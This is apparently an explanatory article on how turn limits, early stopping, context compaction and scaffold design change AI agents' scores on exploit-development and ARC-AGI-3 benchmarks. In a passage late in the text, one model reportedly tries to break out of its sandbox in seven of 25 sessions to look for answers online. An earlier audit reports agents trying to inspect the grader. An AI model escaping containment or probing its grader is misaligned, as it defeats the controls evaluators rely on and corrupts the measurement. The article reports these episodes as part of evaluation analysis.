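Within two hours, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). The time limit ended 24% of Mythos Preview's runs and 36% of GPT-5.5's. Without the limit, Mythos Preview could have scored as much as 41.5% and GPT-5.5 as much as 49.4%, so we can't tell from the two-hour results which model would lead with unlimited time.

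Wang and colleagues then tested two models with a six-hour limit. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first 30 minutes and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview's total rose steeply for an hour, kept rising after the second and had not clearly levelled off by the end. The two-hour limit had therefore lowered Mythos Preview's total but had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.6's. Because of the cost, they did not repeat the test with GPT-5.5, although the original limit had ended a larger share of its runs.

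Together, the configurations in all these experiments solved 239 tasks, compared with 157 for the best single configuration under the two-hour limit. Only part of that 82-task difference comes from the longer limit. The overlaps between models imply that all seven together solved 190 tasks in two hours, 33 more than Mythos Preview alone. The six-hour runs added the other 49, and nearly all of them must have come from Mythos Preview, since Claude Opus 4.6 barely improved. If the six-hour runs were fresh attempts, some of the 49 may be due to luck on a second try.

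The total of 239 means that at least 27% of the tasks are solvable. The true share is unknown, because not every task has a confirmed solution and some of the bugs may not be exploitable.

OpenAI reported that removing the six-hour limit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made little difference. It did not publish scores with the limit in place, so readers can't check the size of the effect.

This result is consistent with OpenAI's claim that a 300-turn limit roughly halved Sol's score on recent browser bugs. At GPT-5.5's pace in ExploitGym, an agent can make more than 1,900 calls in six hours and reaches 300 in less than one hour. If Sol works at a similar speed, the 300-turn limit was far tighter than the six-hour limit.

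### When more steps stop helping

Raising a limit eventually stops improving the score. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng et al., 2026) tested agents on 102 research exercises, each a chain of questions about figures and tables in scientific papers. Most exercises have four to six questions, and the agent succeeds only if it answers all of them correctly. Success rates rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls per question but hardly changed when it went from 10 to 15. Failures caused by the limit dropped sharply with the first increase and only slightly with the second.

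A limit on each question can lower scores a lot when an exercise passes only if every answer is correct. If the limit independently spoils 5% of answers, it spoils at least one answer in 23% of five-question exercises. EpiBench reduces this effect by giving an agent that runs out of steps one last chance to answer from what it has found, so a cut-off run can still succeed.

Dong and colleagues conclude that beyond ten calls, the agents' main problems are finding the right evidence, combining it and remembering it. The test's rules also contribute to the plateau. In exercises that require the agent to reuse earlier evidence, it can't use tools on the final question, so a higher limit on tool calls doesn't directly help there. The plateau applies only to the models tested, and a later model that searches more thoroughly could benefit from 15 calls.

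The effect of a limit is harder to judge when a test runs each task under only one limit. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild or rearrange 3D scenes from images, with limits of 30 to 80 steps depending on the task. It compared eleven configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Configurations that used a larger share of their steps tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. But Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps and scored 48.9 out of 100, about the same as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, which used 33% and scored 48.7.

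Zhao and colleagues warn that this correlation does not show how more steps would affect scores. A struggling agent tends to take longer, so heavy use of the budget can go with low scores even if every agent would benefit from a higher limit. Similarly, across ten models in CLASHarness, those that reasoned more per task had lower pass rates, with a correlation of −0.70. Yet raising the effort setting from low to high significantly improved five of them and harmed only one.

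The average share of steps used doesn't show how often the limit ended runs either. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its allowed steps on average, which could mean that the limit ended most of its runs or that nearly all of them stopped shortly before the limit.

The bounds need a small change for SceneActBench, because it gives partial credit for whatever the agent has built when its steps run out. If the limit ended a share c of the runs, and those runs scored an average of a on a scale from 0 to 1, a higher limit could raise the overall score by at most c(1 − a). With a cut-off rate of 40%, that is up to 20 percentage points if the cut-off runs averaged 0.5, and up to 40 if they scored zero.

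## Agents that stop early or run out of context

Many runs end before they reach the turn limit, because the agent declares the task finished or impossible or because its context window is full. Raising the limit doesn't help these runs unless the software also gets the agent to keep working.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, measured how often this happens on ExploitBench's 41 browser-engine bugs, with a limit of 2,000 turns instead of 300. They ran two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, three times each on every bug. Under the benchmark's original rule, a run ends as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. Kang and colleagues call such a reply a stop response.

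| How the run ended | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| Stop response | 119 (96.7%) | 114 (92.7%) |
| A reply hit the output-length limit | 0 | 9 (7.3%) |
| Context window full | 1 (0.8%) | 0 |
| Software error | 3 (2.4%) | 0 |
| 2,000-turn ceiling | 0 | 0 |

No run reached the turn limit, so raising it further would have gained nothing. The harness could still have held these models back, because it also ends a run at the first stop response. A tester who checked only the turn limit would miss this.

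Only one of the 246 runs filled its context window, mainly because the models gave up long before that point. Both models have a context window of a million tokens. In the earlier order-task example, where the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 per turn, a window of that size would be full at about turn 666, and a 200,000-token window at turn 133. An agent that must work for 2,000 turns therefore needs context compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary.

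### What nudges and summaries added

In a second set of runs, whenever the model stopped, the software sent it a message saying that it had budget left and asking it to continue. When the context reached 850,000 tokens, the model summarised its findings, files, flags, failed attempts and next steps. The software then restarted the agent with the original task and the summary, and left its files in place.

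DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 to 4.90 of the 16 flags, and MiMo's rose from 3.02 to 5.39. MiMo's averages come from one run per bug, and DeepSeek's come from three.

These averages compare separate runs, so luck could explain part of the increase. Kang and colleagues also counted the flags that agents earned after their first stop response within the same run. Of the 116 DeepSeek runs that continued after a stop, 53 earned at least one more flag, as did 22 of 41 MiMo runs. The average gain, including runs that gained nothing, was 1.56 flags for DeepSeek and 1.90 for MiMo. These flags, all of which would have been lost under the original rule, account for about four-fifths of each model's increase.

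Continuing helped DeepSeek more on bugs that a stronger model had already exploited. It gained 2.44 flags on the 21 bugs where Mythos Preview had run its own code in Lee and Brumley's tests, compared with 1.20 on the other 20.

The gains also shrank quickly. DeepSeek earned an average of 1.57 flags per run in turns 101–200 but only 0.04 in turns 501–600. Over the same period, stop responses rose from 1.0% to 41.9% of its turns. These wasted turns explain only a small part of the decline, because DeepSeek still used its tools in about 58% of turns, down from 99%, while its gains fell almost fortyfold.

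Stop responses often came in clusters. Kang and colleagues define a stop burst as at least four stop responses among the last 20. After a burst, DeepSeek earned no more flags before its next summary or the end of the run in 96.1% of cases, and MiMo in 99.6%. A burst is therefore a useful warning that an agent has stalled, but these figures don't show that repeated stopping caused the stall. Flags are rare late in a run anyway, and an agent that has run out of ideas has more reason to stop.

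On the 21 easier bugs, the extra work raised the average cost of a DeepSeek run from $0.21 to $3.36, sixteen times as much for 1.7 times as many flags. A company with a fixed budget might prefer the runs that stopped early. But $3.36 a run is too little to justify leaving the extra flags out of an estimate of maximum capability.

### Summaries that call a goal impossible

A summary frees up context, but it can carry a mistaken conclusion into the next stretch of work. In 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's, at least one summary declared that some flag was impossible to earn. Kang and colleagues used another language model to find these judgments in 1,097 summaries. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and on average rated 92% of the model's labels correct.

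Agents tended to stop sooner when they restarted from a summary that contained an impossibility judgment. DeepSeek's next stop response came after an average of 66 turns with such a summary and 116 turns with one that lacked the judgment. For MiMo, the averages were 81 and 109 turns.

Some of the judgments were wrong. In 43 cases, DeepSeek earned a flag it had earlier declared impossible, and MiMo did so in 18. But DeepSeek earned only 10.6% of the flags it had declared impossible, compared with 21.8% of the same flags in runs on the same bugs where it had made no such judgment. The rates for MiMo were 13.7% and 28.7%.

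That comparison exaggerates the harm. It counts a flag earned at any point in a run without an impossibility judgment, even before the first summary, but in a run with one it counts only a flag earned after the judgment, when the agent has already failed for some time and has fewer turns left. Some of the pessimistic summaries were probably also correct. Kang and colleagues accept that a stalled search may have produced both the judgments and the repeated stopping, and they don't claim to have established the cause.

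### Restarting stalled agents

The paper's own method, SCoRe, has the agent write a summary and restart whenever a stop burst occurs, without waiting for the context to fill up. It also tells the model to list any judgment that something is impossible separately, as an unproven conclusion, and to word it as something it has not yet managed to do. SCoRe requires no further training of the model.

Kang and colleagues compared the methods on the 21 easier bugs. In the table below, coverage is calculated like OpenAI's Cap Percent, but from three runs per bug instead of five.

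| Set-up | DeepSeek, flags per run | DeepSeek, coverage | MiMo, flags per run | MiMo, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at the first stop | 3.51 | 25.3% | 4.10 | 32.4% |
| Nudges and summaries | 5.95 | 49.1% | 6.38 | 53.3% |
| SCoRe | 6.65 | 51.8% | 7.62 | 67.0% |

With SCoRe, MiMo ran its own code on five of the 21 bugs and DeepSeek on two. Neither model did so on any bug when runs ended the first time the model stopped, so under that original rule both would have appeared to lack the most dangerous ability on the benchmark.

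SCoRe's advantage over ordinary summaries is less certain than the benefit of continuing at all. When Kang and colleagues kept the new wording but removed the early restarts, DeepSeek averaged 5.32 flags, fewer than the 5.95 it averaged with ordinary summaries. With early restarts but not the new wording, it averaged 6.14. If impossibility judgments were a major cause of early stopping, the new wording should have helped by itself. The two changes may only work well together, or differences of half a flag may be partly chance. Kang and colleagues also designed the method after studying runs on the same bugs, so it could help less on new ones.

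Frequent summaries can lower a score. When DeepSeek had to summarise at 250,000 tokens instead of 850,000, its average with SCoRe fell from 6.65 to 5.49 flags, slightly below the 5.68 it earned with ordinary summaries at the same threshold. Kang and colleagues suspect that the summaries lost information the agent needed for long tasks. They also tried three other ways of managing the context, which gave DeepSeek between 4.17 and 5.89 flags on the same bugs with the same 2,000-turn ceiling. The lowest score came from letting the agent decide when to compact its context.

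MiMo's 67.0% is higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.5 from ExploitBench's published results on the same 21 bugs, but MiMo was allowed 2,000 turns and GPT-5.5 only 300. GPT-5.5 received nudges but no summaries, and nobody has tested it with SCoRe. MiMo scored lower than GPT-5.5 with ordinary summaries, despite its higher turn limit. Both open-weight models are also newer than GPT-5.5 and could have been trained on the transcripts that Lee and Brumley published. Kang and colleagues note in an appendix that the comparison partly reflects the different budgets and stopping rules. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that MiMo is the stronger model, whereas the rise from 32.4% to 67.0% compares MiMo with itself under the same turn limit.

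### ExploitBench's own test of nudges

Lee and Brumley had already tried nudges in their original 300-turn experiment, after noticing in early trials that some models stopped before using all their turns. Their software sent three kinds of message. The first asked a model that had gone 50 turns without submitting anything to submit what it had. The second, sent at turn 225, gave the number of turns left and told the model to concentrate on the highest flag still within reach. The third asked a model to continue after it had stopped. The software sent these nudges automatically, although The Decoder described them as human hints.

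For each tier, the table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model earned at least one flag on, first without nudges and then with them. It leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7, which never reached any of these tiers.

| Model | Engine control | General control | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
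| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Connection failures between the agent and the model, which ended runs early, roughly tripled in the nudged runs, so Gemini's drop doesn't show that nudges reduced its ability. Gemini did worse even on the benchmark's easiest step, reaching the vulnerable code, which it managed on 29 bugs instead of 40.

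Mythos Preview's drop from 18 bugs to 16 with nudges is probably due to chance. Cheng and colleagues report that the model ran its own code on 21 bugs in at least one version of the test. It must therefore have succeeded on 13 bugs in both versions, five only without nudges and three only with them. Chance could easily produce a five-to-three split.

Lee and Brumley concluded that coaching and context management did not appear to be a capability barrier, although they could save time and money. The higher tiers support the first claim, since the eight public models got past the sandbox on two bugs in total without nudges and two with them. The engine-control tier supports it less well, because GPT-5.5 reached that tier on nine more bugs. Nudges raised the average cost per run for eight of the nine models. The saving came instead from running GPT-5.5 in Codex, which manages the context itself.

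### Why the two studies disagree

Kang and colleagues found larger gains at the higher tiers. Without nudges, none of DeepSeek's 123 runs got past the sandbox. With nudges and summaries, 8.9% did. The gains may have been larger because Kang and colleagues allowed more turns or because they tested different models.

Their use of open-weight models doesn't explain the difference by itself. Lee and Brumley tested three such models, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, and none of them got past the sandbox even with nudges. DeepSeek also wasn't unusually strong to begin with. Its average of 3.07 flags under the original rule is 19% of the maximum, while GPT-5.5 scores 29% without nudges and 34% with them on Lee and Brumley's leaderboard. But nudges affected the nine models very differently, so some other trait of DeepSeek and MiMo, such as a stronger tendency to give up early, could still contribute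 to the difference.

The higher turn limit is a more plausible explanation. Even Mythos Preview's successful runs took an average of 206 turns to get past the sandbox. Under a 300-turn limit, an agent that gives up at turn 150 and resumes after a nudge has only 150 turns left, and a weaker model may need more.

The benefit of extra turns probably comes well before turn 2,000. If DeepSeek kept earning 0.04 flags per hundred turns after turn 600, the last 1,400 turns would have added only about 0.6 flags to its average of 4.90. A 600-turn test with ordinary summaries would therefore have captured most of the flags earned in the 2,000-turn test. With SCoRe, the agent kept earning flags later. In one DeepSeek run, the agent declared the remaining flags unattainable, restarted at turn 1,472 and then ran its own code.

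Lee and Brumley's experiment was also too short to reveal much about context management. On the 21 easier bugs, DeepSeek needed an average of 3.5 summaries per run, so one context window lasted roughly 450 turns. A 300-turn run with the same model would usually have ended before the window was full. Their conclusion may hold for 300-turn runs by models with large windows but not for longer runs.

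The nudges are a third difference. Lee and Brumley's message at turn 225 discouraged models from starting new lines of work, while Kang and colleagues deliberately left the number of remaining turns out of theirs. Separating these explanations would require running the same model at both lengths with the same nudges, for example by running GPT-5.5 for 2,000 turns.

The disagreement also weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that reasoning held the public models back. They base it on the models stalling with turns left, but an agent that gives up too soon also leaves turns unused, so the unused turns don't prove that the models had done all they could.

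### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on ExploitGym

Early stopping can also make a newer model look weaker than its predecessor. In ExploitGym's two-hour test of 898 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.6 and did much less work on each.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 15 | 7 |
| Average time per task | 66.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Average model calls per task | 285.9 | 54.0 |
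| Average model calls per solved task | 102.3 | 102.0 |
| Average cost per task | $21.76 | $3.40 |

Both models needed about 102 calls when they succeeded. Opus 4.7's average run was only about half that long, so many of its runs must have ended before reaching the length of a typical successful run.

Wang and colleagues attribute these short runs to Opus 4.7 having classified bugs as not exploitable, and they saw the same pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They report 36 safety refusals for GPT-5.4 and 23 for GLM-5.1 but give no count for Opus 4.7, so the available evidence points to early stopping rather than refusals.

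Opus 4.6 ran at the highest reasoning effort, "max", while Opus 4.7 ran at a lower setting, "xhigh", which Wang and colleagues chose because they frequently saw the model stop early. The lower effort may also have reduced its score. The grading also differed slightly. Two AI judges checked whether Opus 4.7's successes used the intended bug, but only one, Claude Code, checked those of Opus 4.6. In a comparison with human experts, Claude Code wrongly accepted two of 58 exploits.

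With one attempt per task, the difference between 15 and 7 could also be partly luck. If the two models solved entirely different tasks, equally good models would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. If Opus 4.6 solved all seven of the tasks that Opus 4.7 did, this would happen under 1% of the time.

Making Opus 4.7 continue might not have helped much. Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from working beyond 30 minutes. In ExploitBench, nudges raised the average cost of an Opus 4.7 run by 55%, from $29.56 to $45.78, but the model reached the engine-control tier on 12 bugs with or without them. It may also have been right to stop on some ExploitGym bugs, since an unknown share of the bugs in that benchmark can't be exploited.

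Stopping early was an advantage for a user who pays by the task. Including the cost of failed attempts, each solved task cost about $440 with Opus 4.7 and $1,300 with Opus 4.6.

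## Tools, scaffolds and machines that hold a model back

An agent that has turns left and keeps working can still fail because the scaffold or the test machine doesn't provide something it needs. The scaffold determines which tools the model can call, how it must format commands, what it remembers from earlier turns and whether the software retries after an error. Any of these choices can stop a model from finishing a task it could otherwise do.

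### How a scaffold or a machine blocks a capable model

In the order task, the agent has to find out why a program drops the last order in a file. A debugger, which pauses a program and shows its internal values, would let the agent watch this happen. Without one, the agent has to add print commands and rerun the program after each change, which uses up turns.

Truncated output can hide the fault completely. Suppose the agent prints a list of 5,000 orders, but the scaffold passes on only the first 200 to save context. The missing order should be at the end of the list, so the agent sees nothing wrong and may conclude that the program works.

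A model can also know the right repair but fail to edit the file because of the format the scaffold requires. One scaffold may require the model to quote the exact lines it wants to replace, while another expects a list of changes with line numbers. A model that has practised one format will make more mistakes in the other, and each rejected edit uses up a turn.

Memory matters more as runs get longer. Many models write private reasoning before each command. If the scaffold discards it, the model can see on turn 9 that it changed a line on turn 8, but not why. Compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary, can lose the same information. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out why a fix failed. OpenAI also describes an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session.

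The instructions in the prompt are part of the scaffold. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions adapted from Codex, such as following a project's conventions and avoiding unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise them for the benchmark, but its results table mentions them only for Astra's scores. On the main version of the test, Astra scored 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. The instructions could easily account for differences that small.

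The machine can cause failures that look like the agent's mistakes. If the twelve tests in the order task need three gigabytes of memory and the container has two, the operating system kills the program partway through. Because the crash comes right after the agent's edit, the agent may undo a correct repair.

Restricted permissions can also hold agents back. ExploitBench's containers do not give agents administrator rights. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found that agents tried to use such rights, for example to install software, and every attempt failed. The audit groups these attempts with attempts to inspect the grader, but an agent that tries to install software may just need a tool that the container lacks. The restriction probably did little harm, because the containers already included debuggers, build tools and the full source code.

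The way a scaffold connects to a model affects the cost of a run. The scaffold resends the conversation on every turn, so providers can store the repeated text and charge less for it. Lee and Brumley found that about 99% of this text was reused when they connected directly to the providers, but none was reused when they went through an intermediary service. Connecting directly halved the cost without changing the scores. This difference affects only the tester's bill when the test limits turns, but under a spending limit the same model would get through about half as much work using the intermediary.

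A dropped connection can also be scored as a wrong answer if the scaffold doesn't retry. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks as incorrect if the model's outputs for them are missing. AISI leaves crashed runs out of the calculation, which would give the same model a higher score.

### GPT-5.5 in Codex

ExploitBench compares a plain scaffold with one built by a model's developer. In the main experiment, Lee and Brumley gave all nine models the same six tools: one returned the task, one ran commands, three handled files and one graded an attempt. This scaffold did not manage the context. They then ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, on the same bugs with the same number of runs and turns.

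The table shows the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 reached each stage in at least one run.

| Set-up | Triggering | Engine control | General control | Redirected the program | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | $51 |
| Plain scaffold with nudges | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $67 |
| Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |

On the bug where GPT-5.5 ran its own code in Codex, one of its three runs with the plain scaffold had earned every flag except the last. In Codex, a run earned every flag, including the last, at turn 165 and a cost of $17.80. Mythos Preview completed the same bug in all three of its runs with the plain scaffold.

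A single success is weak evidence that Codex made the difference. If GPT-5.5 had a one-in-three chance of completing this bug with either scaffold, it would fail three times in a row with the plain one about 30% of the time.

The engine-control results are better evidence. Lee and Brumley describe Codex's benefit as real but small, one flag on one bug, and conclude that Codex mainly saves time and money. That summary omits the rise from 13 to 20 bugs in the engine-control tier, an increase of more than half. If Codex succeeded on the same 13 bugs and seven others, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If the two sets of bugs overlap less, chance is a more plausible explanation.

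Codex also did this at a fifth of the cost. Lee and Brumley attribute its better results to its prompts and context management, and its shorter running time to the fact that it stops by itself. So an agent that stops early can do better than one that uses more of its budget, if its scaffold helps it work more efficiently.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the model matters far more than the scaffold, because Codex added one flag while Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs. For this last step, that is clearly true of the two models they compare. But they tested a developer's own scaffold only with GPT-5.5, so the experiment can't show how much Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 would have gained from Claude Code.

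### One bug or two

Published accounts disagree on how many bugs GPT-5.5 completed. Lee and Brumley reported one in a paper dated 15 May 2026. Citing the benchmark's leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues wrote a week later that the only model besides Mythos Preview to run its own code had done so on two of the 41 bugs, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

The most likely explanation is that the leaderboard included a success that the paper did not. On 18 May, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard credited GPT-5.5 in Codex with two bugs, and its cheapest run to achieve code execution cost $14. The only such run by GPT-5.5 in the paper cost $17.80, so the $14 run must be a different one, unless someone recalculated the cost. Combining the paper's three set-ups still gives only one bug, because GPT-5.5 reached the top tier on the same bug with the plain scaffold and in Codex, and on none with nudges.

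The average number of flags GPT-5.5 earned in Codex is also in doubt. The leaderboard of 18 May gives 5.51 out of 16, while The Decoder gives 4.30 for Codex and appears to assign 5.51 to the version with nudges. We therefore can't use the average to determine how much Codex helped. But both the paper and Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 ran its own code only in a proprietary scaffold, so a tester who used only the plain scaffold would have recorded no code execution.

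### What two settings did on ARC-AGI-3

The choice of harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline:

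level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and later levels carry more weight. A harness that makes an agent forget what it has learned can lower the score even if the agent eventually finishes, because every repeated action counts against it.

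In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identified two causes in the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Second, once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages, so Sol also lost its early moves.

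OpenAI then ran Sol keeping its reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this measure. Sol also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, and it thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to start afresh.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since Claude Opus 5 had recently taken first place on the leaderboard with 30.2%. Its explanation is still convincing, because the changes are general and also used in ChatGPT and Codex, and because Sol was trained to work with its earlier reasoning available. OpenAI reports only the changes' combined effect on the score, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

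The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with its 7.8% in the official harness and with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the 38.3% comes from the public games, where Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, so the two settings roughly tripled its score rather than quintupling it. The comparison with Opus 5 doesn't establish which model is better, because both the harness and the set of games differ.

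### GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published results from two harnesses on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. In this harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had done for Sol.

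ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
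| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 points at low. The Adapter runs cost less at every level. On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

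Reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and about three in the Adapter. A model that loses its reasoning after each action has to reconstruct it, and more effort probably helps it do so. The Adapter results show that Astra hardly needs a high effort setting for these games, but a tester who saw only the Standard results would conclude that it does. The Adapter scores are so close to 100%, however, that they leave little room for differences to appear.

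Astra could have finished every game and still scored 62.7%. An agent that completed every level but needed 26% more actions than the baseline on each one would score about 63%. Because the formula squares efficiency, a moderate loss of efficiency can produce a large gap between harnesses. The drop from 98.0% to 17.5% at low effort is too large for a moderate loss to explain, because an agent that finished every level would have needed about 2.4 times the baseline number of actions to score that low.

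OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. In a footnote, OpenAI says Astra ran with two changed settings, but the table doesn't show that the older models ran without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and The Decoder says the same of Opus 5's. TNW had printed the mismatched comparison in its own launch coverage.

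| Comparison | Astra | Older model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Sol, as OpenAI printed it | 99.9% | 7.8% | 12.8 |
| With Sol, both in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 8.0 |
| With Opus 5, as OpenAI printed it | 99.9% | 30.2% | 3.3 |
| With Opus 5, both in the Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% | 2.1 |

Astra leads in either case. The closest available match to its Adapter score is Sol's 38.3% with the same two settings, which would make Astra's score 2.6 times Sol's. But Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, and in the official harness Sol did better on those than on the semi-private ones. With both settings, Sol would probably score lower on the semi-private games, and Astra's lead would then be larger.

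TNW, drawing on reporting by Fortune, also says that Sol's corrected score of 11.5% on the June–August browser bugs came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for the model. If TNW is right, additional reasoning may account for some of the six-point gain over the original 5.5%, and the 300-turn limit that OpenAI blames may have lowered Sol's score less than the footnote implies. The 11.5% would also be a poor guide to what paying customers can get from Sol.

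### Letting the model build its own tools

Neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses gives the model a place to run code, and several people have tried adding one. 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes how the developer Jeremy Berman ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 25 public games. The model had a command for making moves and a log of what had happened so far, but no internet access. Berman's prompt did not tell it to write any particular kind of program.

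Opus 5 completed 24 of the 25 games in a single attempt and scored 96.2%. It wrote 269 programs with almost 12,700 lines of code, including a program to read the board for every game, a search function for 23 and a working simulator for nine. The whole run cost $540. Writing programs first was cheaper than reasoning through each move because the model could write a function once and run it thousands of times.

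The rise from 30.2% to 96.2% overstates the effect of the tools by an unknown amount. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard and the higher one from the public games, which developers may have used in training since the benchmark's release in March. 新智元 also describes Berman's figures as accuracy, which may not be the same measure as ARC Prize's efficiency score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, but the company is promoting its product.

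Berman gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same set-up in Codex, and it scored 73.7%, using about three times as many actions as Opus 5. OpenAI got a far lower score, 38.3%, on the public games without code tools, though the same doubt about the measure applies. In seven of the 25 sessions, Sol also tried to break out of its sandbox to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. The attempts could not help Sol because it had no internet connection. With open internet access, some of its successes might have shown only that it could find the solutions.

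ARC Prize also tested Astra with code tools, in a harness called PRO-LONG. Astra wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for individual games, and ARC Prize saw no attempts to break out. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. That is a fair objection to comparing the scores with the human baseline, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what Astra can do at work, where it will usually have a computer.

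A scaffold can also contain the solution the model was supposed to find. In tests with Duke University before the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that people had built a special harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% largely measured the builders' knowledge of that game. Berman's scaffold contained no code specific to the benchmark, so Opus 5 had to work out the rules itself. Testing a scaffold on tasks its builders have never seen is a good way to tell whether the solution comes from the scaffold or the model.

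### One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each

ARC Prize prefers a common scaffold for its main results, as do Lee and Brumley. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the software around it, and expects a truly general system to manage with a minimal interface. Lee and Brumley go further and claim that any difference between models in their plain scaffold is directly attributable to the models.

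That claim is true only if the scaffold affects all models equally. Suppose that model m scores

S(m, h) = a(m) + b(h)

in harness h, where a(m) depends only on the model and b(h) only on the harness. The difference between two models in the same harness is then a(m₁) − a(m₂), and the effect of the harness cancels out. But if a particular harness suits one model better than another, the formula needs a further term, c(m, h), which doesn't cancel. The difference in scores then also includes c(m₁, h) − c(m₂, h), even though both models used the same software.

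A scaffold's effect can differ greatly between models. With ExploitBench's nudges, GPT-5.5 reached the engine-control tier on nine more bugs, but Claude Opus 4.7 gained none at that tier. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold could move Kimi K2 Thinking's score more than GPT-5's. Even a plain scaffold favours models that work well without help.

Even a minimal interface may put some providers' models at a disadvantage. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the fair way to compare models, and that its dispute with OpenAI was about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the official harness may have handicapped Sol more than Opus 5, and part of the gap between 7.8% and 30.2% would come from the harness.

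Giving each model its best scaffold has a different weakness. A model's maximum capability is its highest score in any scaffold, but testers can try only a few, so every measured score is a lower bound. If OpenAI spends weeks adapting a scaffold to its own model and runs a competitor's model with default settings, the comparison partly measures that extra work. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% has this problem, although the two settings behind Astra's score are standard features that any developer can switch on.

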